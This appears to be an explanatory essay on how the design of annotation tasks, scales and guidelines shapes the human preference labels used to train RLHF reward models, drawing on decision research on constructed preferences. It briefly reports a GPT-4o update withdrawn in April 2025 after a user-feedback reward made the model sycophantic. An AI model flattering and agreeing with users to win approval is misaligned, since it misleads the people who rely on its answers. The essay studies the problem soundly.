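# How the design of annotation tasks shapes human preference data for RLHF, and what standards it should meet

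## How human preference labels are collected and used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model, usually a language model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, to produce outputs that people's recorded judgments favour. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as how warm a reply should be or which of two poems is better. Usually, a person called an annotator reads two responses to the same request and records which one is better, and this record is called a preference label.

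Whoever designs an annotation task chooses the screen, question, instructions, answer options and often a time limit, which together make up the instrument. Decision researchers have found that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already had, so there is reason to expect the instrument to affect the label. Practitioners have had little research to guide them on which features of the task change labels, by how much, and what to do about it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls interface design "more of an art than a science", since researchers have hardly studied how small changes in an interface affect the people who use it.

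### One item, from prompt to trained model

In one of Lambert's examples, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Response A warmly offers a sentence of sympathy, then suggests doing one quick practice run, picking the one or two points that matter most, and resting. Response B bluntly tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep, and stop overthinking it. Both are reasonable. One annotator may choose A because it is kinder, while another may choose B because it is short. An annotator might also answer differently if asked which response is "more helpful" rather than which they would prefer to receive.

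Both responses come from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers. The annotator compares them on a scale chosen by the task's designer. Some scales have five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better"; Anthropic's early work on Claude used eight points and no tie. In the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The resulting data doesn't distinguish a hesitant choice from an emphatic one.

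The developer next fits a reward model to the labels. This is normally a copy of the instruction-trained language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for each response. The fitted model can score any response, including ones that no annotator has seen, which the last stage requires. In that stage, the language model writes new responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the standard early example, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and another 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. For the second set, the reward model's scores replaced human comparisons.

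Some developers do not use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses. This simplifies training considerably, but it uses the same labels, so any effects of the annotation task's design on those labels remain.

### Who does the labelling

Hired annotators do much of the work. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In Lambert's account, a relatively small contract for preference data costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyer and vendor first agree on instructions, which are long documents full of corner cases and priorities. They then revise their goals and methods as the first batches come in, and the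 buyer expects to discard a larger share of those batches than of later ones. Labels from the first and sixth weeks may therefore have been collected under somewhat different goals and methods, even though they are in the same dataset.

Vendors also recruit professionals. Mercor, one of the largest vendors, says about 30,000 work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026; roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). One of them, a former journalist called Katya in the article, took a job scoring chatbot conversations on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Her briefing began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she could no longer stay awake. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a similar workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers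 and new graduates with advanced degrees. These people may know their own fields very well without being practised at judging chatbot replies.

Preference labels also come from ordinary users. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two answers to the same query and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that users know what they wanted and know the subject of their own question better than a stranger would. However, they have no reason to take care. A company can test hired annotators with questions whose answers it already knows, or ask them for the same judgment twice, but it can do neither with users who came for help with their own tasks. Training on user feedback can also change a model in ways its developer dislikes. According to *What is RLHF*, a guide by the data vendor Toloka, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after an added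 reward based on user feedback had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree.

Paid annotators follow written guidelines to judge responses to other people's prompts, whereas users judge responses to their own prompts without guidelines. If their labels differ, comparing the two datasets alone won't show whether the people or the task caused the difference.

### Preference labels beside checkable rewards and AI judges

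In the standard recipe of 2022, preference labels supplied the whole reward. Developers now also use checkable tasks, where a program decides the reward by, for example, checking a sum or running code against tests. Such a program cannot judge whether a panicking presenter needs sympathy. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from a single pipeline with one reward model, through open recipes in 2024 that added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, to the large-scale reasoning training of DeepSeek R1 in 2025. By 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one. DeepSeek R1's recipe ended with a stage that mixed checkable rewards with reward models for general preferences, and Lambert writes in his chapter on reasoning models that such models "still utilize large amounts of RLHF".

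Recent research still uses these labels. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains a reward model to predict which of two websites people will prefer, using the same loss function as InstructGPT. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) turns people's judgments of how AI agents handle private information into a training reward. Its training prompts have between two and six annotators each, with a median of two, so most pairs have too few annotators for percentages like those in the arithmetic below to be meaningful.

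AI models now do much of the judging. Song's survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a general move from human to AI judges for reasons of cost and consistency. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. But AI judges often still depend on human labels, directly or indirectly. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses pairwise preference data to train a judge that scores responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and rewards the judge for recovering the human ordering. The link to human labels is less direct in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), where the judges learn from the verdicts of a stronger AI judge.

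AI judges can answer differently from people. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-expert annotators and four AI models compared the same 150 pairs of responses, one from before a round of training and one from after it. The human majority called 40.7% of the pairs ties, and the AI majority 23.3%. People chose the response from after training in 50.7% of pairs, and the models chose it in 63.3%. The comparison was small, and the people also disagreed among themselves, with individual tie rates from 34.0% to 46.7%.

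Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI data is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI data is low-noise and high-bias. Human data is low-bias only if annotators' errors are mostly random. An annotation screen that influences all annotators in the same direction biases their labels, and Lambert's list of known problems, which includes a preference for long answers and certain formatting, suggests that human labels contain substantial bias. How much harm the screen's influence can do depends on how the reward model converts choices into scores.

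### From choices to scores

The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a score, r, and that the chance of someone choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score means something only in comparison with another. To fit the reward model, the developer picks the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the labelled pairs:

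loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) )

The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores the chosen response two points below. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 60% of labels on the presentation item favour the warm response, A. The average loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals the observed share, so the reward gap d = r_A − r_B satisfies 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If another layout, with the same two responses and the same kind of annotators, raises the share to 70%, the gap becomes ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, about twice as large. A real reward model has to fit many pairs at once, so its gaps would only approximate these values. Because the formula has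 no term for the layout, any effect the layout has on the labels is counted as a difference in quality between the responses.

Collecting more labels reduces sampling error but doesn't remove the difference between the layouts. With 100 labels from the first layout, the observed share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points; with 10,000 it is about half a point. But the share still approaches 60% with the first layout and 70% with the second, so a developer who used only one would have a precise estimate and no sign that the other layout would give a different result.

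The last stage of training can turn a difference of ten percentage points in the annotations into a much larger difference in the model's behavior. In Song's formulation, training maximizes reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the starting model. The exact solution multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by exp(d/β), where d is the reward gap between them. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies those odds by about 58, and a gap of 0.85 by nearly 4,800. Actual training runs may end up far from the exact solution, so these figures indicate the direction of the effect more than its size.

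### Random error and shifts in one direction

Reliability is how consistently an instrument gives the same result when someone uses it again on the same item. A bathroom scale is reliable if you step on it twice and read the same weight. Validity is how well a label measures what it is meant to measure. If a teacher grades essays by word count, the grades will be perfectly reliable but a poor measure of writing quality. An instrument effect is a change in labels caused by changing the instrument while the items stay the same. Customers may well tip more for the same coffee and service when a café's card reader suggests 15, 20 and 25% than when it suggests 5, 10 and 15%.

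Random error comes from unreliable judging, such as a misclick, a lapse of attention, or a coin toss between two responses that seem equally good, and it can favour either response. Cai and Li give a case in which a user chooses one model 60% of the time. The user may have paid full attention, with the better model deserving to win 60% of the time. Or the better model should have won every time, but the user's attentiveness was only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to choosing at random four times out of five. The data are identical in both cases. Carelessness of this sort moves the better model's share of choices towards one half and shrinks the fitted gap, however many labels are collected, but with enough labels it won't put the worse response ahead.

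A shift in one direction can reverse the reward model's ranking of a pair. If 45% of annotators would choose A under one layout and 55% under another, the fitted gap between A and B goes from −0.20 to +0.20. A shift can also affect how the model scores responses to prompts that no annotator read. For example, if a layout makes long responses look thorough, it pushes annotators slightly towards the longer response in every pair where the lengths differ, and the reward model learns to favour length in general. Misclicks don't have this effect because they have no common pattern for the model to learn.

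To measure how the design of a task shifts labels, a collector has to give the same items to comparable annotators under two different designs and compare the results. Agreement among annotators who use the same design can't reveal the shift, because they are all exposed to the same influence, and a strong influence would produce high agreement. The comparison can show that one layout yields a preference rate of 60% and the other 70%, but not which figure is valid. If annotators already had a settled preference, at least one layout distorted it, but if they formed their preference during the task, there may be no true figure to measure.

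## Theory: constructed preferences and the 1999 building code

The idea that people may construct a preference only when someone asks about it comes from the psychology of decision making. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews about two decades of experiments that support this idea. Economists, by contrast, have traditionally assumed that people already have preferences and can report them, perhaps with some error.

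Much of the evidence concerns procedure invariance, the principle that two equivalent ways of asking should rank the options in the same order. This holds for physical measurement, where the same stone turns out heavier whether you compare two stones on a balance or weigh each one on a kitchen scale. But people's preference rankings can depend on the method.

### One pair of bets, two answers

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted that people would choose one bet from a pair and yet put a higher price on the other. Several experiments bore this out, and in 1973 they reported a repeat on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, using chips worth 25 cents each. One of their pairs offered a likely small win, called the P bet, and an unlikely large one, called the $ bet:

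- P bet: an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- $ bet: a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

The two bets are worth the same on average:

P bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips

$ bet: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 13.17 − 4.17 = 9 chips

Each player first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the $ bet higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher. A researcher who asked only for prices would have reported a large majority for the $ bet and missed the near tie in choices.

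This inconsistency can cost people money. Suppose a player prefers the P bet but values it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 14. An experimenter could sell her the $ bet for 14 chips, swap it for the P bet, which she likes better, and then buy the P bet from her for 8. She again has no bet, and she has lost six chips. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that they could keep doing this to people who stuck to the pattern.

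Economists disliked the result, and in 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists. They added special incentives and let people say they were indifferent, but the reversals persisted. According to Slovic, researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in market experiments with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Annotators comparing the tone of two replies are unlikely to get such feedback, since nobody can show them that they lost something by choosing the warmer reply.

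### Why choosing and pricing disagree

A price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the money in the bet. Someone pricing the $ bet seems to start from the 79 chips and adjust down too little for the poor odds. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced some cash prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. In another experiment, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman had people compare each bet with a fixed cash amount, to trace the cause of each reversal. Only 10% of reversals came from circular preferences. In the other 90%, people's prices were inconsistent with their choices, mostly because they had overpriced the $ bet.

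Asking people to choose between options introduces its own bias. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people had to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme. The researchers argue that people making a choice favour whichever attribute seems most important, because going by that attribute takes less effort than working out a trade-off and is easier to justify.

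If the same thing happens in annotation, people who must pick between a friendly reply and a slightly more accurate one will lean towards accuracy, because it is easy to defend. If they were asked instead how much inaccuracy they would accept for a kinder tone, they might give tone more weight. This prediction comes from experiments on bets and public programmes, so it needs testing on chatbot replies.

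Slovic expects people to construct preferences mainly when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, as with jobs, homes or surgical treatments. To simplify the choice, they may ignore whatever the options share, drop differences that seem minor, or bring in a new consideration that favours the option they are leaning towards. In the previous section's example of the panicking presenter, an annotator who has never thought about how much sympathy a chatbot should offer may set aside the advice on practice and sleep, because both replies give it, and decide based on the one sentence of sympathy.

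The annotator must also decide what the item is about. In *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* (1999), Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick argue that nobody can interpret a stated preference without knowing how the person understood the task. People add details to a sketchy survey question until it feels real enough to answer, and they leave details out of a complicated real-world choice. A two-line prompt from a stranger is sketchy enough that annotators have to fill in details. One may picture a nervous student and another a manager who presents every week, and they could label the pair differently even if they agree about how to treat each kind of user.

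### Measurement as architecture

These findings caused practical problems in environmental economics. Governments wanted to know how much the public valued wetlands or clean air. One method, contingent valuation, is to ask people what they would pay, in a hypothetical market, for an improvement. Few people have thought about such a price. When Irwin and colleagues had people compare better air quality with an upgraded computer, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer.

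Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic responded in 1993 that survey designers should work as architects, helping people build "a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists uncovering something already there. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extended the metaphor by asking for a building code. Cities have building codes because some of an architect's many choices lead to collapse. Payne and colleagues likewise describe faults that can arise while people construct a preference and offer guidelines for reducing them. The journal published commentaries by Gregory (1999) and by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz, who titled his *Defensible Preferences and the Public*.

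The change of metaphor affects how a researcher should respond to an instrument effect. Schwarz (1994), writing about contingent valuation, contrasts two positions. If people have "articulated values", meaning ready-made answers, an answer that changes with the context shows that the method is bad, and researchers should revise it until the dependence goes away. If people have only "basic values" from which they work out particular answers, dependence on context is normal, and researchers should design an instrument that helps people work out their answers. Suppose a developer finds that two layouts give preference rates of 60% and 70% for the same pair. On the articulated-values view, the developer would look for a neutral layout. On the basic-values view, there may be no neutral layout, and the developer has to give reasons for choosing one over the other.

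### Faults, remedies and their counterparts in labelling

One fault that the 1999 paper describes is that people may "solve the wrong problem" (quoted in Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), working with options or objectives that they would not consider the most important if they thought about it more. A person might choose a flat for its view and realise after moving in that the commute mattered more. Several decision researchers therefore advise people to think about their objectives before they look at the options. An annotator could likewise read the prompt and decide what a good reply should do before seeing either response.

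Payne and colleagues also draw on decision analysis, a field that helps people make difficult decisions by breaking them into parts. In multiattribute utility assessment, one of its main techniques, people judge each attribute of an option separately, decide how much each should count, and add up the weighted results. Scoring a response against a weighted rubric follows much the same steps.

The decision analyst Robert Clemen calls the argument "circular" in *Decision Modeling and Behavior in Complex and Uncertain Environments*, a 2008 collection edited by Kugler, Smith and colleagues. Researchers reject simple survey questions because the questions shape the answers, and then recommend decision analysis, whose methods also shape the answers. For instance, an attribute tends to get more total weight when the analyst splits it into parts. One explanation is that people start by giving every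 item on the list equal weight and don't adjust enough afterwards.

A made-up rubric for the presentation item shows how this could reverse a label. Suppose the warm response scores 9 for tone and 6 for advice, and the blunt one scores 5 and 9. With equal weights, the warm response wins 7.5 to 7.0. Now suppose the designer splits advice into "correct" and "practical", and the annotator gives each response its old advice score on both. Advice now makes up two thirds of the total, so the blunt response wins 7.7 to 7.0, even though the annotator's opinion of the two responses hasn't changed.

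Clemen does not reject such methods, since some known biases are regular enough to correct. For example, analysts can estimate how far people's weights have moved towards equality and then adjust them. *Improving Preference Assessment* (Carlson and Bond, 2006) cites the 1999 code among approaches that fit the remedy to the distortion, and lists several such remedies from other researchers. The table sets some of the remedies in these sources beside possible counterparts in annotation. The last column is an inference, because the researchers were writing about purchases, policies and business decisions.

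| What can go wrong | Remedy in decision research | Possible counterpart in labelling |
|---|---|---|
| People judge by whichever objectives come to mind | Consider objectives before looking at the options | Show the prompt first and ask what a good reply should do |
| The response scale changes the answer | Ask in several ways, on different scales | Collect both a choice and separate scores for a sample of pairs |
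| The wording favours one option | Consider more than one version of the problem | Ask some annotators which response is better and others which is worse |
| Splitting a criterion gives it more weight | Estimate the bias and correct the weights | Try two versions of the rubric on the same responses and compare the weights |

These remedies take time, and some would double the number of judgments, so applying all of them to every pair in a large dataset would be unreasonable. A developer could use them on a sample to find out which distortions are large enough to matter.

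### Design or prediction

According to Payne and colleagues, the code must also suit the purpose of the valuation, which may be design or prediction. A supermarket that wants to predict which cereal will sell should watch people choose quickly from a crowded shelf, because that is how they shop. Making them reflect on sugar and fibre first could make the forecast less accurate. But a patient choosing between two operations needs help working out what matters, even if the result differs from a first reaction.

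Such help risks imposing the helper's priorities. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that doctors who explain options to patients are helping to construct the patients' preferences, and should do this consciously while taking care not to dominate. Written guidelines for annotators carry the same risk. A long list of considerations may help annotators notice things they care about, or it may just lead them to repeat the developer's priorities, which are then recorded as human preferences.

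RLHF developers can have either purpose. A developer who wants to know which reply users will like when they skim it on a phone is making a prediction, so the labelling task should resemble that situation as closely as possible. Deciding how a model should respond to someone in distress is closer to design, and probably calls for considered judgments. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows that data suited to prediction can be unsuited to design. Users' immediate reactions may well have predicted what they would click on next time, but OpenAI did not want a model built on those reactions.

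Reflection can sometimes also improve prediction. Carlson and Bond describe a 1980 study in which Wright and Kriewall used a survey to predict, a year in advance, where high school students would apply to college. Some students first studied a list of college features, thought about their preferences and made a practice choice. Their survey answers predicted their applications better than the other students' answers did. But applying to college is a slow and careful decision, so the exercise made the survey more like the actual choice. For a reply that users read in five seconds, the same exercise could make the labelling task less like actual use.

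Measuring success is harder when the purpose is design. Clemen calls a decision method "weakly effective" if informed judges prefer the choices it produces before anyone knows how they turn out, and "strongly effective" if people who use it get more of what they want in the long run. As of 2008, almost no studies had compared decision analysis with other methods on the long-run standard. A method of collecting preference labels would pass the weak test if annotators still stood behind their labels after thinking them over. It would pass the strong test if the trained model served its users better, and checking this requires training models on labels from different instruments and following the results.

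### Showing people the range of possibilities first

Carlson and Bond tested an easy form of preparation. Before making a choice, some participants read about features the options might have, such as the materials used in backpacks, without learning which option had which. Carlson and Bond expected people to react to each feature straight away ("I like nylon") and then rely on those reactions, rather than on irrelevant cues, when choosing. They crossed this preparation with influences already known to change choices. In the last of four experiments, participants wrote their own list of features instead of reading one.

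| What differed between groups | Choice counted | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of dollar bills, or of clouds, on the page | Cheaper backpack | 46.7%, 11.1% | 7.1%, 28.6% |
| Told to keep one holiday booking, or to cancel one | Destination with no extreme features | 64.2%, 44.1% | 63.6%, 60.4% |
| Two hotels, or the same two plus one clearly worse than hotel B | Hotel B | 55.2%, 79.2% | 82.1%, 75.0% |
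| The same hotel choice, with participants listing features themselves | The better hotel of the matching pair | 56.3%, 76.4% | 58.1%, 60.8% |

Each influence moved choices by 20 percentage points or more without preparation, but none of the differences was statistically significant with it. The holiday experiment is the most convincing, with 204 participants and a gap that shrank from 20 points to 3. The backpack experiment had only 68 people across four groups, and preparation left a gap of more than 21 points in the opposite direction. That gap could easily be chance in such small groups, but the experiment does little to show that preparation removed the influence.

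For hotels, however, reading the list of features raised hotel B's share from 55% to 82% among people who saw just two hotels. Neither group saw a decoy, so preparation had apparently changed the preference it was supposed to protect. Hotel B had a huge outdoor pool and two Jacuzzis, and the list may have got people thinking about those features. When participants wrote their own lists, the decoy's effect also nearly disappeared, but hotel B's share in the two-hotel group rose only from 56% to 58%.

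This suggests asking annotators to write down what they want from a reply before they read the candidates. Giving them a ready-made list of criteria is quicker and makes them agree more with one another, but it might shift all their judgments in the same direction. It is also unclear whether the benefit would last. The participants were students making a choice about a familiar product or holiday, whereas an annotator on the two hundredth prompt of the week may write the same few words every time.

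Another approach is to let people answer in terms of something they know from outside the experiment. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* reports 22 studies on everyday purchases in which irrelevant context affected the prices people said they would pay less than it affected their choices. People could base their answers on market prices, and the researchers expect the advantage only where a product's attributes are related to its market price. Chatbot replies have no market prices, so annotators have little outside the task on which to base a score out of ten.

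### Practice, confidence and stability

Practice can make preferences more stable, and Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied which kinds of practice work. They needed something nobody had an opinion on yet, so they paid 84 students to listen to unpleasant noises. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points that counted towards the student's pay. One group began by reading descriptions of noises, and a second group read the descriptions and heard the noises. A third made easy choices, in which one noise matched the other in loudness and length but earned fewer points. The last group made hard choices with real trade-offs. All the students then made 45 comparisons among ten new noises and divided 100 points among the ten.

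A comparison counted as inconsistent if the student later gave fewer points to the noise they had chosen. The groups' total inconsistencies did not differ significantly in Hoeffler and Ariely's planned statistical tests. Students who began with hard choices showed no significant trend in consistency over the 45 comparisons, while the other groups started out less consistent and improved. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude from this difference in trends that facing trade-offs early made preferences settle sooner.

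Their result on confidence was clearer. Students who had practised on easy choices expressed stronger preferences than those who had practised on hard ones, but were no more consistent. They had apparently learned that choosing was simple. If the same applies to annotators, a qualifying round of obvious pairs would lead them to click "much better" more readily without making their judgments more consistent. Practice pairs should include some in which each response is better in a different way.

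In a further experiment with 182 participants, some chose between two products, such as microwaves or bicycles, while others only read about them. All then estimated how important each attribute was and gave a range around the estimate. Those who had chosen gave somewhat narrower ranges, though the difference was only marginally significant. This result is consistent with Lambert's observation that buyers discard more of the early batches of preference data, since annotators may still be working out what they think during the first week. But their later labels are not necessarily more valid, because annotators who settle into stable preferences on one instrument may have adopted its bias.

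*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* (2013) describes a fuller programme of practice and presents it as a first step towards applying the 1999 code. People first train by applying values supplied by the analyst to tasks unrelated to their own decision, then practise on a familiar decision before turning to the real one. Two managers of oyster habitats went through the programme. The researchers checked the managers' final weights for the bias found in the road safety problem, where the most important attribute gets extra weight in a choice, and the weights appeared to be free of it.

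Results from two people can show that the procedure is feasible, but they are very little evidence of whether it works. If 40% of people would ordinarily show the slant, two people picked at random would both be free of it 36% of the time without any training. The programme also assumes a long, supervised session about a single decision. A developer might be able to run such sessions for the people who write the guidelines, but hardly for everyone who labels data.

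### Preferences people bring with them

The strongest objection to the constructive view is that people clearly have some preferences before anyone asks about them, such as the dislike many people have of loud noises. Hoeffler and Ariely partly agree. They argue that nobody approaches each decision as a blank slate, and that ignoring past experience every time would be a poor way to live. They compare a first-time parent buying a pushchair, who can't tell whether a heavy one is sturdy or just awkward, with a parent who has owned a heavy one and is certain about wanting a light one. On their account, the constructive view describes the first parent well, while the second fits the economists' assumption that preferences already exist.

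Carlson and Bond take a similar middle position, treating an observed preference as a combination of an underlying preference, the effect of irrelevant context, and random noise. The underlying preference seems to be strong in some cases, since only three people in one of their hotel experiments and six in the other picked the hotel that was clearly worse than another on offer. The casino bets, by contrast, had the same average value, so the method of asking could easily decide the answer. The method probably matters most when the options are close or each is better in a different way.

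The inherent view therefore fits labelling tasks in which annotators have a standard before they start. A chemist comparing a right and a wrong explanation of a reaction doesn't need to construct a preference for the right one. If changing the layout changed the chemist's label, the developer could reasonably call that an error and fix the layout. Users who judge answers to their own questions may also know what they wanted, at least when the question was specific.

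The constructive view better fits the panicking presenter and most comparisons of tone, length or humour by people who did not write the prompt. Some annotators may have no opinion on the pair and answer because the task requires it. A dataset will usually contain both kinds of judgment, often within the same pair, as when one response is friendlier and the other has a date wrong.

AI researchers were discussing constructed preferences by 2002, when Carenini and Poole's workshop paper *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* considered what the psychological findings mean for computer systems that ask people about their preferences. The paper also describes a shift in decision analysis from starting with the available options to starting with what people value. Standard RLHF comparisons start with the options. Asking first what a good response would achieve is closer to starting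 with values.

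## Documents: what developers tell annotators to judge

A developer who wants annotators to start from values has to tell them which ones, usually in written instructions. In 2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each published some account of what they had asked annotators to judge. All three wanted a chatbot that helps people without misleading or hurting them, but they gave annotators very different amounts of guidance.

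### Three sets of instructions from 2022

OpenAI's instructions were the most detailed. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It asked them to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" and explained each word with examples. A helpful response uses clear language, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume "football" means American football. A truthful response to a question with a false premise corrects the premise.

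Because these qualities can conflict, OpenAI told annotators to rank truthful and harmless responses above helpful ones in most cases. Except on high-stakes subjects such as therapy or legal advice, they could put a much more helpful response first if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless. In borderline cases they asked themselves which response they would "rather receive from a customer assistant".

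However, OpenAI wrote these instructions for the final evaluation of its models. When it collected the labels used to train the reward model, it told annotators to put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that doing otherwise would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. The evaluation instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which they describe as "what we really care about". Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note, and one response supplies it while the other declines. An annotator would probably prefer the first response under the training instructions and the second under the evaluation instructions.

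OpenAI also stopped asking annotators whether each response was "potentially harmful", a question it used early in the project, because they had to speculate about how someone would use the text. For example, a list of insults is harmful coming from a customer service bot but useful to someone building a filter for insults. OpenAI switched to narrower questions, such as whether a response denigrates a protected class or contains violent content.

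Anthropic defined much less. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), workers chatted with a model and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful", but largely let them use "their own intuitions" about what helpfulness and harmfulness meant. The researchers hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the data as valuable as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. When they first reviewed who was producing the data, they found that roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of it.

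For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* response. The researchers came to believe that this made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. One likely reason is that each conversation continued from the worse response, so the data contained few examples of a chatbot handling a hostile user well. The researchers advised others to have workers mostly pick the better response.

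For its chatbot Sparrow, DeepMind instead wrote separate rules and asked annotators whether a response broke them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes two of the rules: "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". Such a label records what was wrong with a response, which an overall ranking doesn't. Annotators still have to use judgment, and they may disagree about whether a suggestion to put a tenth of your pay into a pension is financial advice or common sense.

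Agreement rates under these instructions fit the idea that detailed instructions make people more consistent, but they are weak evidence for it. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, when random clicking would give 50%. The two rates come from different pairs of people judging different prompts, and OpenAI had selected its annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers. A second group of InstructGPT annotators, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with one another more often, about 77% of the time.

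### What annotators did with the instructions

Instructions record what a developer asked for, but annotators may do something else. Anthropic asked its workers to reward honesty, yet they often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, but someone who read only the instructions might reasonably assume that somebody had checked the response labeled "helpful and honest".

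OpenAI may have had the opposite problem, with annotators following an instruction too well. InstructGPT tended to hedge when it should have given a direct answer. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it wrote that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this came partly from telling annotators to reward "epistemic humility", a willingness to admit uncertainty. To confirm this, they would have needed to collect labels with and without the instruction and train a model on each set.

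Some guidance never enters the formal instructions. OpenAI's researchers answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and revised the instructions as the project went on. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT therefore reflects their own preferences as well as their annotators', and they do not claim that either group is the right source of preferences for everyone.

### Three roles for an annotator

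Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, asks why an annotator's judgment should count for anything, and distinguishes three possible answers.

The first is extension, in which annotators apply the designers' existing view of what the model should do because the designers don't have time to apply it to every response themselves. If an annotator and a designer disagree, the designer can overrule the annotator.

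Annotators may instead supply evidence about something the designers don't know. This could be a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or a community's opinion, such as whether people in a particular country would find a joke offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence are irrational unless they have better evidence from elsewhere.

On the authority view, annotators have a right to decide because they represent the population. Designers then have a reason to comply even when they think the annotators are wrong, much as a government has a reason to accept an election result it considers a mistake.

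The table summarises how the choice of role affects task design. Evidence has two rows because facts and community opinions need different methods.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to word the question | How to check answers | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels | Usually one verdict per item |
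| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether annotators agree | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't treat disagreement as error | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't treat disagreement as error | By a fair procedure, such as majority vote |

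One objection to the authority view is that annotators can hardly have authority over a company they work for and answer to. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then follow their rulings, and a company could likewise commit to accepting a panel's decisions. But the company would have to make that commitment and recruit a representative panel. InstructGPT's annotators would not qualify as representative, because they were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia who had passed OpenAI's screening.

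### One item: "is this reply harmful?"

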